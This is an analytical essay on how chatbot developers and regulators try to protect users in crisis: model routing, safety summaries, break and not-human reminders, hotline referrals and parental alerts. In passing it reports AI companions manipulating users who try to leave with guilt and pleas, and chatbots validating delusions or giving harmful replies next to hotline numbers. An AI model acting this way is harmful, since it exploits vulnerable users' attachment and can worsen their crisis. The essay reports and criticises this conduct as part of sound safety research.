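A developer can keep a faster or more popular model for ordinary use and switch to a better-behaved one when a conversation turns dangerous. OpenAI announced a plan like this on September 2, 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company.

### How the routing worked

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that the router would soon send a conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking when the system detected signs of acute distress, even if the user had selected a different model.

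The test began on the last weekend of September. Bellan (2025) reports in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that OpenAI considered GPT-5-thinking its best model for high-stakes safety work. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router judges each message separately and that any switch is temporary. Suppose GPT-4o has been answering the user who writes that nobody would miss her, and the router flags that message. The reasoning model writes the next reply. If she then asks for a pasta recipe, GPT-4o probably answers again. ChatGPT tells her which model is active only if she asks.

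Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. A broad trigger makes some sense because a false alarm only gives the user some slower replies from a different model, although that angered some people.

### What became of it

OpenAI sent sensitive conversations mainly to the reasoning model for only about a week. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to recognize and support people in distress. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* reports that the company then announced it would send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, partly because that model is fast.

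In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which can decide when to reason before answering. This moved part of that decision from the router into the model's weights.

On December 11, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder concluded that this also ended safety routing for those users. The change may have made little difference in a crisis, because OpenAI had already been sending sensitive messages to a fast model for two months.

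By late 2026, reasoning in ChatGPT had become largely a setting. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), paying users have had GPT-6 Sol and free users GPT-6 Luna since October 7, with reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High. The October release notes don't mention safety routing. Neither does OpenAI's May 2026 announcement about sensitive conversations, which instead describes further training and notes about earlier risk. The September 2025 routing has therefore probably ended for free users and may have ended for everyone, though OpenAI could still raise the reasoning level in risky conversations without announcing it.

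### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI expected reasoning models to do better because they were trained with a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the rules and practices applying them, rather than having to infer them from ratings alone.

The developer gives a model requests together with the relevant safety rules, and the model writes out how the rules apply before answering. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developer keeps the good ones. The developer deletes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the remaining text, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the rules.

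A fast model might respond to the enthusiasm of the driver who hasn't slept for two nights and feels invincible. A reasoning model could first note that these are possible signs of mania, recall a rule against encouraging such beliefs, and then tell him not to drive.

OpenAI says its tests show that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist prompts designed to get around them. That resistance could matter when a user disguises the purpose of a question, as OpenAI's lawyers say Adam did. But neither claim is specifically about crises, and following rules more consistently helps only if the rules are good. The Raines object to guidance that told ChatGPT not to quit conversations about self-harm. A reasoning model trained on that guidance might have kept Adam talking even more reliably.

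### Do reasoning models respond better in a crisis?

When OpenAI announced the routing, it was unclear whether it would help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*. The article mentions a promising result from Spiral-Bench, which tests whether models reinforce a simulated user's delusions. Reasoning models were far less likely to do so, and more often pushed back, calmed the situation or recommended professional help. But their training also differed from that of the older chat models in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning itself helped.

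Better evidence would come from a fast and a reasoning version of the same generation. In November 2025, OpenAI published test results for such a pair in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's discussion of the results compares each version with its own predecessor:

| Area | GPT-5.1 Instant (fast) | GPT-5.1 Thinking (reasoning) |
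|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania, difficult test conversations | Slightly worse | Better |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania, real use | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, difficult test conversations | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Emotional reliance, real use | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide, real use | No change | Better, low confidence |

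The reasoning version improved more often, but it could still be worse than the other model. The real-use results are also uncertain because bad replies are rare and OpenAI had tried the new models on relatively few users. Thinking did worse than its predecessor on self-harm prompts that included images, which is worrying because Adam sent ChatGPT photographs of his injuries.

A month later, in a more direct comparison, GPT-5.2 Instant scored about as well as reasoning models, or better, on most of OpenAI's safety tests, including those for mental health and emotional reliance, The Decoder reports. OpenAI used this result to justify ending the automatic switching. If OpenAI is right, the advantage of a reasoning model had mostly disappeared within three months of the first routing test.

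OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, doesn't settle whether more reasoning makes replies in a crisis safer, because the company ran the safety tests only at the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI says this setting covers the vast majority of use. That makes it a sensible choice for measuring what most people experience, but the tests don't compare it with higher settings.

The card does show how much models can change without a higher reasoning setting. In one set of tests, another program plays a difficult user and adapts to the chatbot's replies over a long conversation. The scores are the share of the chatbot's replies that complied with OpenAI's policies:

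| Model | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 91.1% | 97.7% | 96.5% |

The June update cut the share of bad replies about self-harm from 14.8% to 3.3%. The share rose to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced that model for paying users. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression but says it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. By October, OpenAI reported scores of about 99% for its newer models in extended simulated conversations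 about self-harm, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

A router that sent people from the June model to GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest setting might have made their conversations about self-harm less safe, even though Sol was newer and more capable. The developer has to know which model handles crises better before it can route people usefully.

### A guardrail that depends on a second model

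A router writes nothing itself, so all the benefit of routing comes from the dispositions of the second model.

Suppose the first model answers a share *a* of risky messages badly, the second model answers a share *b* badly, and the router sends a share *t* of risky messages to the second model. The share of bad replies is then

(1 − *t*)*a* + *tb* = *a* − *t*(*a* − *b*).

If *a* is 10%, *b* is 2% and *t* is 60%, routing reduces bad replies from 10% to 5.2%. Making the second model the default would reduce them to 2%, because it would also answer the messages that the router misses. Once the developer has retrained the first model to be as good as the second, *a* equals *b* and routing no longer reduces bad replies. This may have happened with OpenAI's router in the autumn of 2025.

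By the same formula, if the router catches only a tenth of the risky messages, bad replies fall only to 9.2%, no matter how many rules the second model has learned. The router is likely to miss delusions. The entrepreneur who allegedly came to believe he had cured sleep apnea may have sounded excited rather than distressed. A conversation about a medical invention also isn't obviously sensitive or emotional, so even OpenAI's broad trigger could have left him with GPT-4o.

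Another problem is that the second model reads the earlier exchanges, including any in which the first model agreed that the user had made a great discovery, and it may agree too. The value of *b* could therefore be much higher after weeks of validation than in a fresh conversation. The offline tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. In these tests, the reasoning version did better than its predecessor on delusions and mania but slightly worse on emotional reliance, so reasoning didn't reliably overcome the effect of the earlier replies.

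The inherited text can also help, since the second model may respond to a warning sign that the first did not. Its reply then stays in the conversation and becomes part of the first model's input when that model takes over again. One good reply may be enough to change how the first model responds, but the results above don't show whether it is.

Returning the user to the first model is a problem mainly when her next message looks harmless. She might write that nobody would miss her, get a careful reply from the reasoning model, and then ask a factual question whose answer could help her hurt herself. A router that reads only that question would send it to the first model. Keeping the reasoning model active for the rest of the conversation would avoid this, although she could still start a new conversation.

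Independent tests suggest that by mid-2026 the safeguards in chatbot apps added little to the models' own replies. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It compared the apps with the same developers' APIs, which let other companies' software use the models. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. If routing or another hidden safeguard had been improving many replies, the apps should have done better. But OpenAI may have ended its routing by then, so this is weak evidence about the routing OpenAI tested in 2025.

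### Passing on a note about earlier risk

On May 14, 2026, OpenAI announced changes that deal more directly with a user who comes back later. They included the safety summaries, which carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. If a user writes on Monday that nobody would miss her and asks a harmless-looking question in a new conversation on Thursday, neither a router nor a good reasoning model would detect a problem from Thursday's conversation alone. With a summary of Monday's conversation, the model that answers can connect the two.

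Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant, and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognize danger that emerges gradually within one conversation. When it does, it should refuse the unsafe part of a request and help with the rest where it safely can.

OpenAI reported these gains in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

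| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These are OpenAI's own tests, in conversations written to imitate high-risk situations, and the company didn't publish the underlying rates. "Improved by 50%" could mean several things. If the rate of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before, because the new rate can't exceed 100%, so the earlier model failed at least a third of these tests. If the rate rose by 50 percentage points, the earlier model failed at least half. If failures fell by half, they could have gone from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. OpenAI's wording fits the first meaning best, and if that's what it means, ChatGPT had been handling these cases badly until the spring of 2026.

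The notes did well in OpenAI's checks, averaging 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance across more than 4,000 evaluations, though they scored lower for factual accuracy. An error in a note could make ChatGPT too cautious, or not cautious enough, in a later conversation.

Like routing, a summary depends on something first detecting the danger. With a summary, the original model can continue the conversation without a second model taking over, but it must tend to act on what the summary says.

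The 50% gain in long single conversations probably came mostly from the new training rather than the summaries, since the model could already read everything the user had written there. The 39% gain across conversations presumably required both the summaries and the training to use them. OpenAI didn't report how the newly trained model did without the summaries, so it is unclear how much they contributed to that gain.

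## Do break reminders and time limits prevent harm?

A timer goes off after a set period, whatever the user has written. Unlike a router or a safety summary, it doesn't have to detect danger, so in principle it could reach people whom classifiers miss.

### Four measures

A break reminder suggests that users pause, and they can dismiss it. By October 2025, OpenAI had added such reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. A not-human reminder tells users that they are talking to a machine. A time limit stops them from chatting once they have used their allotted time. A cutoff ends a conversation because of its content. Claude can end conversations with some abusive users, though not when someone may be at risk of harm.

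In October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, Fortune (2025) reports. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over time. Teenagers would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters. The change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

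The company said it acted partly because regulators and the press had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Critics of guardrails make a similar argument, but the company was not reporting a finding of its own. Closing the chat requires an age check but no crisis detector, and it also ends all the harmless conversations.

### What the law requires

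Two American states and China now require some of these measures. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), is narrower. It applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant such as ChatGPT seems to fit California's definition more easily.

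China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 5, 2025 | July 15, 2026 |
| Not-human reminder | For anyone, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; for known minors, always, and again at least every three hours | For all users, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | For all users, with an additional prominent notice to anyone who shows signs of overdependence |
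| Break reminder | For known minors, at least every three hours | None | For all users, a reminder to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use |
| Duty in a crisis | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content; refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm; refer those users to crisis services | Calm users in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help; if there is a clear threat to life, intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
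| Penalty | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to 100,000 yuan in serious cases; up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers |

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as required for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone.

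If a 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for seven hours through the night, California's law requires an operator that knows his age to remind him at least twice. Each of the other laws requires three reminders. If he instead talks for two and a half hours every evening, California requires no timed reminder. New York's notice doesn't mention a break, although the governor described the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to a release on Flack Broadcasting's site.

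The crisis duties in all three places still depend on detecting a crisis. From July 2027, California operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but that count won't show whether anyone followed a referral. China's duty goes furthest because someone outside the conversation must be told about the danger. Providers there must also ask users for a guardian or emergency contact at registration, whereas ChatGPT's trusted contact is optional.

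China is also the only one of the three to regulate the chatbot's disposition directly. Its rules forbid catering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. An earlier version of California's bill would have required reasonable steps against manipulative strategies for maximizing engagement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Legislators dropped that requirement and kept the timer, which is far easier to check.

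### Does risk rise with time spent?

The case for timers assumes that long chatbot use contributes to harm, and there are reasons to think so. OpenAI concedes that its safety training can weaken in long conversations. A feedback loop between a delusional user and an agreeable chatbot also takes many exchanges to develop, and long hours of chatting may replace sleep and time with other people.

Time spent with a chatbot can mean the length of one sitting, the hours per day, or the months since a person started using it. Break reminders usually measure only the length of a sitting, and there is little evidence that long sittings are a warning sign. In a survey of companion chatbot users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they already knew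 fewer people.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults about their own dependence on chatbots. How often they used one and how their use had changed seemed to indicate dependence better than session length did. Someone who opens an app 20 times a day for ten minutes each time spends more than three hours on it but never sees a reminder set for three hours of continuous use.

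*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice. Those who used it more intensively at first were more likely to be using it later, with the odds nearly doubling for each one-unit rise in intensity (odds ratio 1.95). They also later confided in it more and used it more for companionship. The study links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Surveying people twice helps show what came first, but a third factor, such as worsening depression, could still cause both the chatting and the lower well-being.

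Experiments can better separate cause from effect, and two of them point in somewhat different directions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

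With about 90 people in each group, a trial like this can reliably detect an average effect only if it is moderate or larger, roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. It would almost certainly miss a severe harm that affects one user in a thousand.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people stop using AI, and they became less lonely than a control group. The benefit didn't depend on their previous daily hours of use (p = 0.965), but it was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer (p = 0.021). Participants estimated their own hours, and such estimates are often poor, so the study may have missed an effect of daily use. Still, if months of use matter more than daily hours, a timer that resets with each session misses the more important factor.

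### What a reminder would have to do

None of these studies tested a reminder. Giving up AI is a far stronger intervention than a notice that a user can easily dismiss, so the deactivation result is weak evidence about whether break reminders work. OpenAI's October 2025 figures don't help either, because they measure how well the model replied, not how many people took a break.

OpenAI could test this by showing reminders to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half later shows signs of crisis. If 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning without reminders, and reminders reduced that by a tenth, the test would need about a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI easily has enough users for such a test, but few outside researchers could recruit that many people.

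The chatbot itself may also counteract a break reminder. An audit summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, including guilt and the fear of missing out. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a general sample. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received manipulative replies, such as a plea not to leave because the chatbot existed only for them.

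A user who takes a reminder's advice and says goodbye may then get a reply designed to keep her talking. To prevent this, the developer would have to change how the chatbot handles goodbyes, by retraining it or rewriting its instructions. China's rules also require the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not to obstruct her by continuing the conversation. The audit covered companion apps, so general assistants such as ChatGPT may behave differently.

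Even if everyone obeyed break reminders, they would come too late to prevent some harm. Mathias Habib's family says he used ChatGPT only occasionally before the conversations they blame. Testers have drawn harmful replies from chatbots within 20 turns. At two minutes a turn, 20 turns take 40 minutes, well before any legally required reminder about time is due.

### Can a reminder that it's a machine do harm?

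Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue in an opinion paper that reminders that a chatbot isn't human may be useless or even harmful for the people lawmakers most want to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know their companion isn't human. The reminders are based on the opposite assumption, that people become attached because they forget what they are talking to. Many of these people confide in the chatbot because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment, so reminding them that it is a machine could make them more attached.

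A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may also make a lonely person feel lonelier if it is their only source of support, and the two researchers warn that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) who felt there was no one else described something like this without any reminder: "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI".

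This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Interrupting a painful conversation to remind someone that a chatbot is a machine could have a better or worse effect than their simply knowing it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. On their view, China's extra notice to users who seem overdependent is badly timed because it targets the people most likely to be hurt.

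Some users develop delusions about a chatbot, such as that it is conscious or is passing on messages from the dead. A standard notice may not help them, because they usually know that they are using software, and the notice doesn't address what they believe about it. A chatbot that agrees with them can also explain the notice away in its next reply.

### Ending a conversation or letting it continue

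Research on companion chatbots gives some support to the worry that an automatic cutoff, which Adam Raine's parents want, could abandon a person in crisis. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites findings that disruptions to an established companion can leave users feeling distress, rejection or loss. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes similar reports from Replika users after the company abruptly changed or ended their chatbot relationships. But losing a companion of many months hurts more than losing one ChatGPT conversation, so these findings probably overstate the harm of a single cutoff.

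Whether an automatic cutoff is worthwhile depends heavily on the model. Suppose a share *g* of conversations about self-harm is going well. Let *C* be the harm of ending one of those, and *H* the harm of letting a bad one continue. If ending a bad conversation costs nothing, a cutoff for all of them does more good than harm when

(1 − *g*)*H* > *gC*.

If 40% of the conversations are going well, the cutoff is justified as long as *H* is more than two-thirds of *C*. If 95% are going well, the cutoff ends 19 good conversations for every bad one, so *H* has to be more than 19 times *C*. *H* could be that large, because a bad conversation might lead to a death, but so might ending a good one in which the chatbot was persuading someone to call for help.

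The Raines' demand therefore made the most sense for a model that often failed, as they allege GPT-4o did with their son. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. If that holds in real use, retraining has weakened the case for this guardrail.

A developer could also base the cutoff on the chatbot's replies rather than the user's distress. If a filter caught the model encouraging suicide, the product could remove that model from the conversation. So that the user isn't left alone, it could then offer a crisis line and a new conversation with a safer model, without the earlier replies agreeing with the user. Like other output filters, though, this one would catch open encouragement of suicide far better than months of gentle validation.

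## Do hotline messages and alerts bring people to help?

Nearly every large developer's safeguards include a crisis line, but the line helps only if the person in crisis uses it. An alert to a parent or friend can help even if the person doesn't, but alerts have other problems.

### What the products offer

The simplest ways to direct a user to help are a hotline that the model names in its reply and a banner that the product adds. Some products also offer a message to someone the user knows or a digital safety plan, which is a short guide the user writes for getting through a crisis. In the most forceful approach, staff review the conversation and call emergency services.

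ChatGPT names hotlines in its replies, can show a panel with a local crisis line, and can alert an adult's trusted contact or a teenager's linked parent. When OpenAI launched the teen mode in August 2026, it extended the parental alerts to possible eating disorders.

According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Claude shows a banner with helplines for the user's location and a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit. The banner then does not reappear for about two hours. If a user dismisses it at midnight and gets worse at one o'clock, she has to rely on the model's reply.

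Gemini's stated policy in February 2026 was to give only crisis resources if the risk appeared high. California's law on companion chatbots presumably requires Character.AI to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Those users should mostly be adults, since Character.AI has closed open-ended chat to minors.

Few, if any, chatbot developers contact emergency services yet. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no developer that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a person. OpenAI says in *Introducing parental controls* that it is working on a process for contacting emergency services, for example if there is an imminent threat to life and it can't reach a parent.

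### Showing the right number

For a hotline message to help, the chatbot has to show it, the number has to work in the user's country, and the user has to read the message and call. Then someone has to answer, and the call has to do some good.

Chatbots often don't mention a hotline in the first place. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT for Teens named one in only 23% of its replies to prompts that needed a crisis response. It gave some kind of medical resource in 74%, down from 77% before the launch, according to Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. The 74% is fairer to OpenAI, because advice to see a doctor today can be a good answer to some of these prompts, but it still means that about a quarter of the replies offered no medical resource.

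Chatbots can also give a crisis number late or not at all. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* tested older models, and only three of its seven chatbots gave a phone number in a suicide scenario. Gemini gave the American suicide hotline several times. Claude and a Character.AI chatbot each gave a number once, two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts. Claude gave 911 rather than a suicide hotline.

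Outside the United States, the hotline number a chatbot gives may be wrong. In tests run in another country for *Between Help and Harm*, models commonly gave generic or American contacts. The researchers warn that such a contact is useless and may also undermine the user's trust when she is most vulnerable.

This problem is easier to fix outside the model. A model can be trained to offer a hotline, but its weights don't contain the user's location. A product can usually estimate that location from the user's internet connection and pick the number from a directory, as Anthropic's banner does. OpenAI also says its helplines are localized. Neither company reports in these announcements how often the number is right.

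### Do people use the services?

The best evidence on whether people follow a referral comes from *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019). It studied the app Koko, then run by a company as a network where people posted about stressful situations and other users replied, rather than as a chatbot like ChatGPT. The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups. Of these users, 1,580 wrote a post that Koko's classifiers labelled as a possible crisis, with human moderators checking the less certain cases. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem.

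The control group then went on using the app. Koko asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest of that group saw a menu of common worries and could tap one to read a short answer. Someone who feared a visit from the police, for example, could learn that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

At least five hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes, so about 11 people would have to go through the extra step for one more to use a crisis service. But only 41% of users replied. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and the number of people needed rises to about 23.

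The trial is good evidence that a few sentences about people's fears can make them more likely to seek help. It can't show whether the list had any effect, because both groups saw it. The researchers also relied on users' own reports, which look doubtful. Of the users who had told Koko they were not in crisis at all, 41% later said they had used a crisis service, about the same share as everyone else. The researchers suspect that some of these users had denied a real crisis. Others may have counted a quick look at a website as trying a service. Morris was also a co-founder of Koko.

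Among the reluctant users, 53% said they just wanted to chat, and 43% didn't want anyone to call the police. ChatGPT is always available to someone who just wants to chat, so a user who sees a referral can ignore it and keep chatting. But a well-trained model could do what Koko's menu did, but better, by asking the user why she doesn't want to call and answering her particular fear, which an ordinary banner can't do.

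A later tool from some of the same researchers did not have the same success. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts, using six short surveys a day for two weeks. Whenever a participant rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10, ResourceBot offered crisis services and tried to address any objections. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterward. Their most common reasons for not using one were that the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things on their own, and that it would take too much time or effort.

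A result of zero among only 36 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, still well below the rates in the Koko trial. The low threshold may explain part of the difference, since many participants may not have needed a crisis line when ResourceBot appeared. They had also seen a reminder about crisis services at the end of every survey, whereas Koko's users were new to the app. Someone who has discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months is probably more like ResourceBot's participants, because she is already familiar with hotline messages.

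No comparable figures are available for chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the help they offer, but not how many people take it up. Anthropic could probably find out easily. Its banner links to a helpline directory through a web address specific to Claude, so someone could count the visits. Anthropic could also show half of the flagged users the current banner and half a version that answers common fears. This would repeat the Koko trial on a much larger scale while still offering everyone a helpline.

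### Does the help work?

Developers have little control over what happens once a person calls. Anthropic warns users that they may have to wait and suggests trying another line in the meantime. It also says studies consistently show that crisis counseling reduces distress, but it doesn't name any. Even if it does, counseling can't help people who won't call. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalization.

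In a "warm handoff", a professional personally connects a patient with the next person who will care for them. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral for teenagers with depression and anxiety. A phone number on a screen is much closer to an electronic referral than to a warm handoff.

A user can write a safety plan without making a phone call. She lists her warning signs, things that help her cope, people she can contact and ways to make her surroundings safer. Koko's version takes about five minutes and requires no account. Clinicians normally write the plan with the patient, while Koko's user follows prompts alone, so evidence from clinics may not apply. Anthropic advises users to make a plan when they feel steadier, but the banner offering it appears when the conversation suggests distress. Users could come back to it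 later, but Anthropic doesn't report how many do or whether the plans help.

Suppose a chatbot shows a hotline number in 75% of the conversations that need one, and the number is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of users read it, 20% of those call, 90% of the callers get through, and the call helps 70% of them. Multiplying these hypothetical rates shows that about 8% of the people who need help would get it this way. Showing the hotline every time would raise this only to about 10%, while doubling the share who call would raise it to about 15%.

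### A hotline next to a harmful reply

A chatbot can also refer someone to help and, in the same conversation, give replies that make things worse. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI installs parental controls following teen’s death* (2025) describes excerpts from Adam Raine's chats where this happened.

Counting hotline referrals measures whether a chatbot's developer follows a rule, but it is a poor measure of whether the user is safe. Two chatbots that name a hotline whenever a user mentions suicide would both get a perfect score, even if one encouraged her to talk to her sister and the other told her that her sister would never understand. The number of referrals can even rise as a chatbot gets worse, because one that keeps a despairing user talking for months has more occasions to name a hotline than one that persuades her to see a doctor in the first week.

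The therapists who judged the seven older chatbots found similar limits. They said the chatbots didn't connect users to crisis services, weren't directive enough and didn't assess risk properly. Adding a phone number would fix only the first problem.

Defenders of hotlines can reply that a referral has few downsides and helps some people. Each week, roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If hotline messages led 1% of them to make a call they would not otherwise have made, that would be about 13,500 calls a week. Anthropic accepts unnecessary banners for this reason, saying it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it.

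This is a good reason to keep hotlines in chatbots, whatever else the developer does, but it doesn't excuse a harmful reply that appears alongside one. A sensible safety test would fail any conversation that contains a harmful reply, even if it also lists hotlines, and would separately measure how many users go on to get help.

### Alerting a parent or trusted contact

After seeing a hotline message, the person in crisis still has to make contact themselves, and they may be in no state to do it. An alert notifies someone else who can step in. A mother, for example, can go into her son's room, stay with him and take him to a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do.

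Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check teenagers' possible self-harm and eating disorder cases before a parent receives an alert. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI warns that alerts "are not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns. NPR's *Report says teen safety features on ChatGPT don't work* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes ChatGPT as alerting parents "right away", which could easily give parents a different impression.

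Alerts can be slow. Over several weeks of mental health tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute received four alerts, some hours or days after the first message showing a crisis, Raj reports. The delay after linking, which OpenAI says is about three hours, can explain only some of the missing alerts, because the institute had linked some of its accounts for longer, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). An alert two days late may still help a teenager whose crisis lasts for weeks, but it would be too late for one in immediate danger.

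Many teenagers may have no linked parent to alert. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that these teenagers still get the teen mode, but their parents get no notifications. If a fifth of teenage users had a linked parent, even perfect alerts would cover only that fifth.

Human review also slows alerts, but without it many more families would receive alarming messages about teenagers whom the classifier had wrongly flagged as at risk.

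Privacy is a harder problem, because people may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if they know someone else could be told. Researchers have the same worry about studies in which staff phone participants who report high risk. Coppersmith and colleagues cite an investigation of these calls that found mixed evidence that participants changed their answers. If alerts do lead some teenagers to hold back, the classifier will have fewer signs of risk to detect, and the chatbot's replies will be worse as a result. Leaving transcripts out of the alert should make teenagers less likely to hold back, though a teenager may care more about her parents finding out at all than about how much they learn.

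Some teenagers are at risk from the parent or guardian who would receive an alert. Tech Edition (2025) noted that when OpenAI introduced parental controls, it didn't explain how they would work in these cases. OpenAI's current rules don't describe any step where reviewers consider whether a parent is safe to tell. A teenager can link only one parent or guardian, and OpenAI notifies that person if she unlinks the account. Even an alert without a transcript could lead an abusive parent to question or punish her.

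Adults are better off because they choose their contact and have a chance to reach out before OpenAI sends any alert. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, and let reviewers decide whom to alert. The reviewers would have to judge the family from the teenager's messages alone, but they would have another adult to alert when a teenager has described abuse.

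An emergency call would bypass the family, but it could frighten people away from asking for help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that forced rescues can be especially risky for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Many of Koko's users didn't want the police called, even though police visits were rare. If ChatGPT began calling the police about self-harm, some people would probably stop confiding in it, so OpenAI would have good reason to call only when there is an imminent threat to life.

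There is little evidence yet on whether alerts prevent harm. OpenAI justifies trusted contacts by citing expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That makes the idea plausible, but a company's warning that a friend may be suicidal is different from a close friendship. OpenAI could find out whether alerts help by asking contacts a week later whether they got in touch and what happened next.

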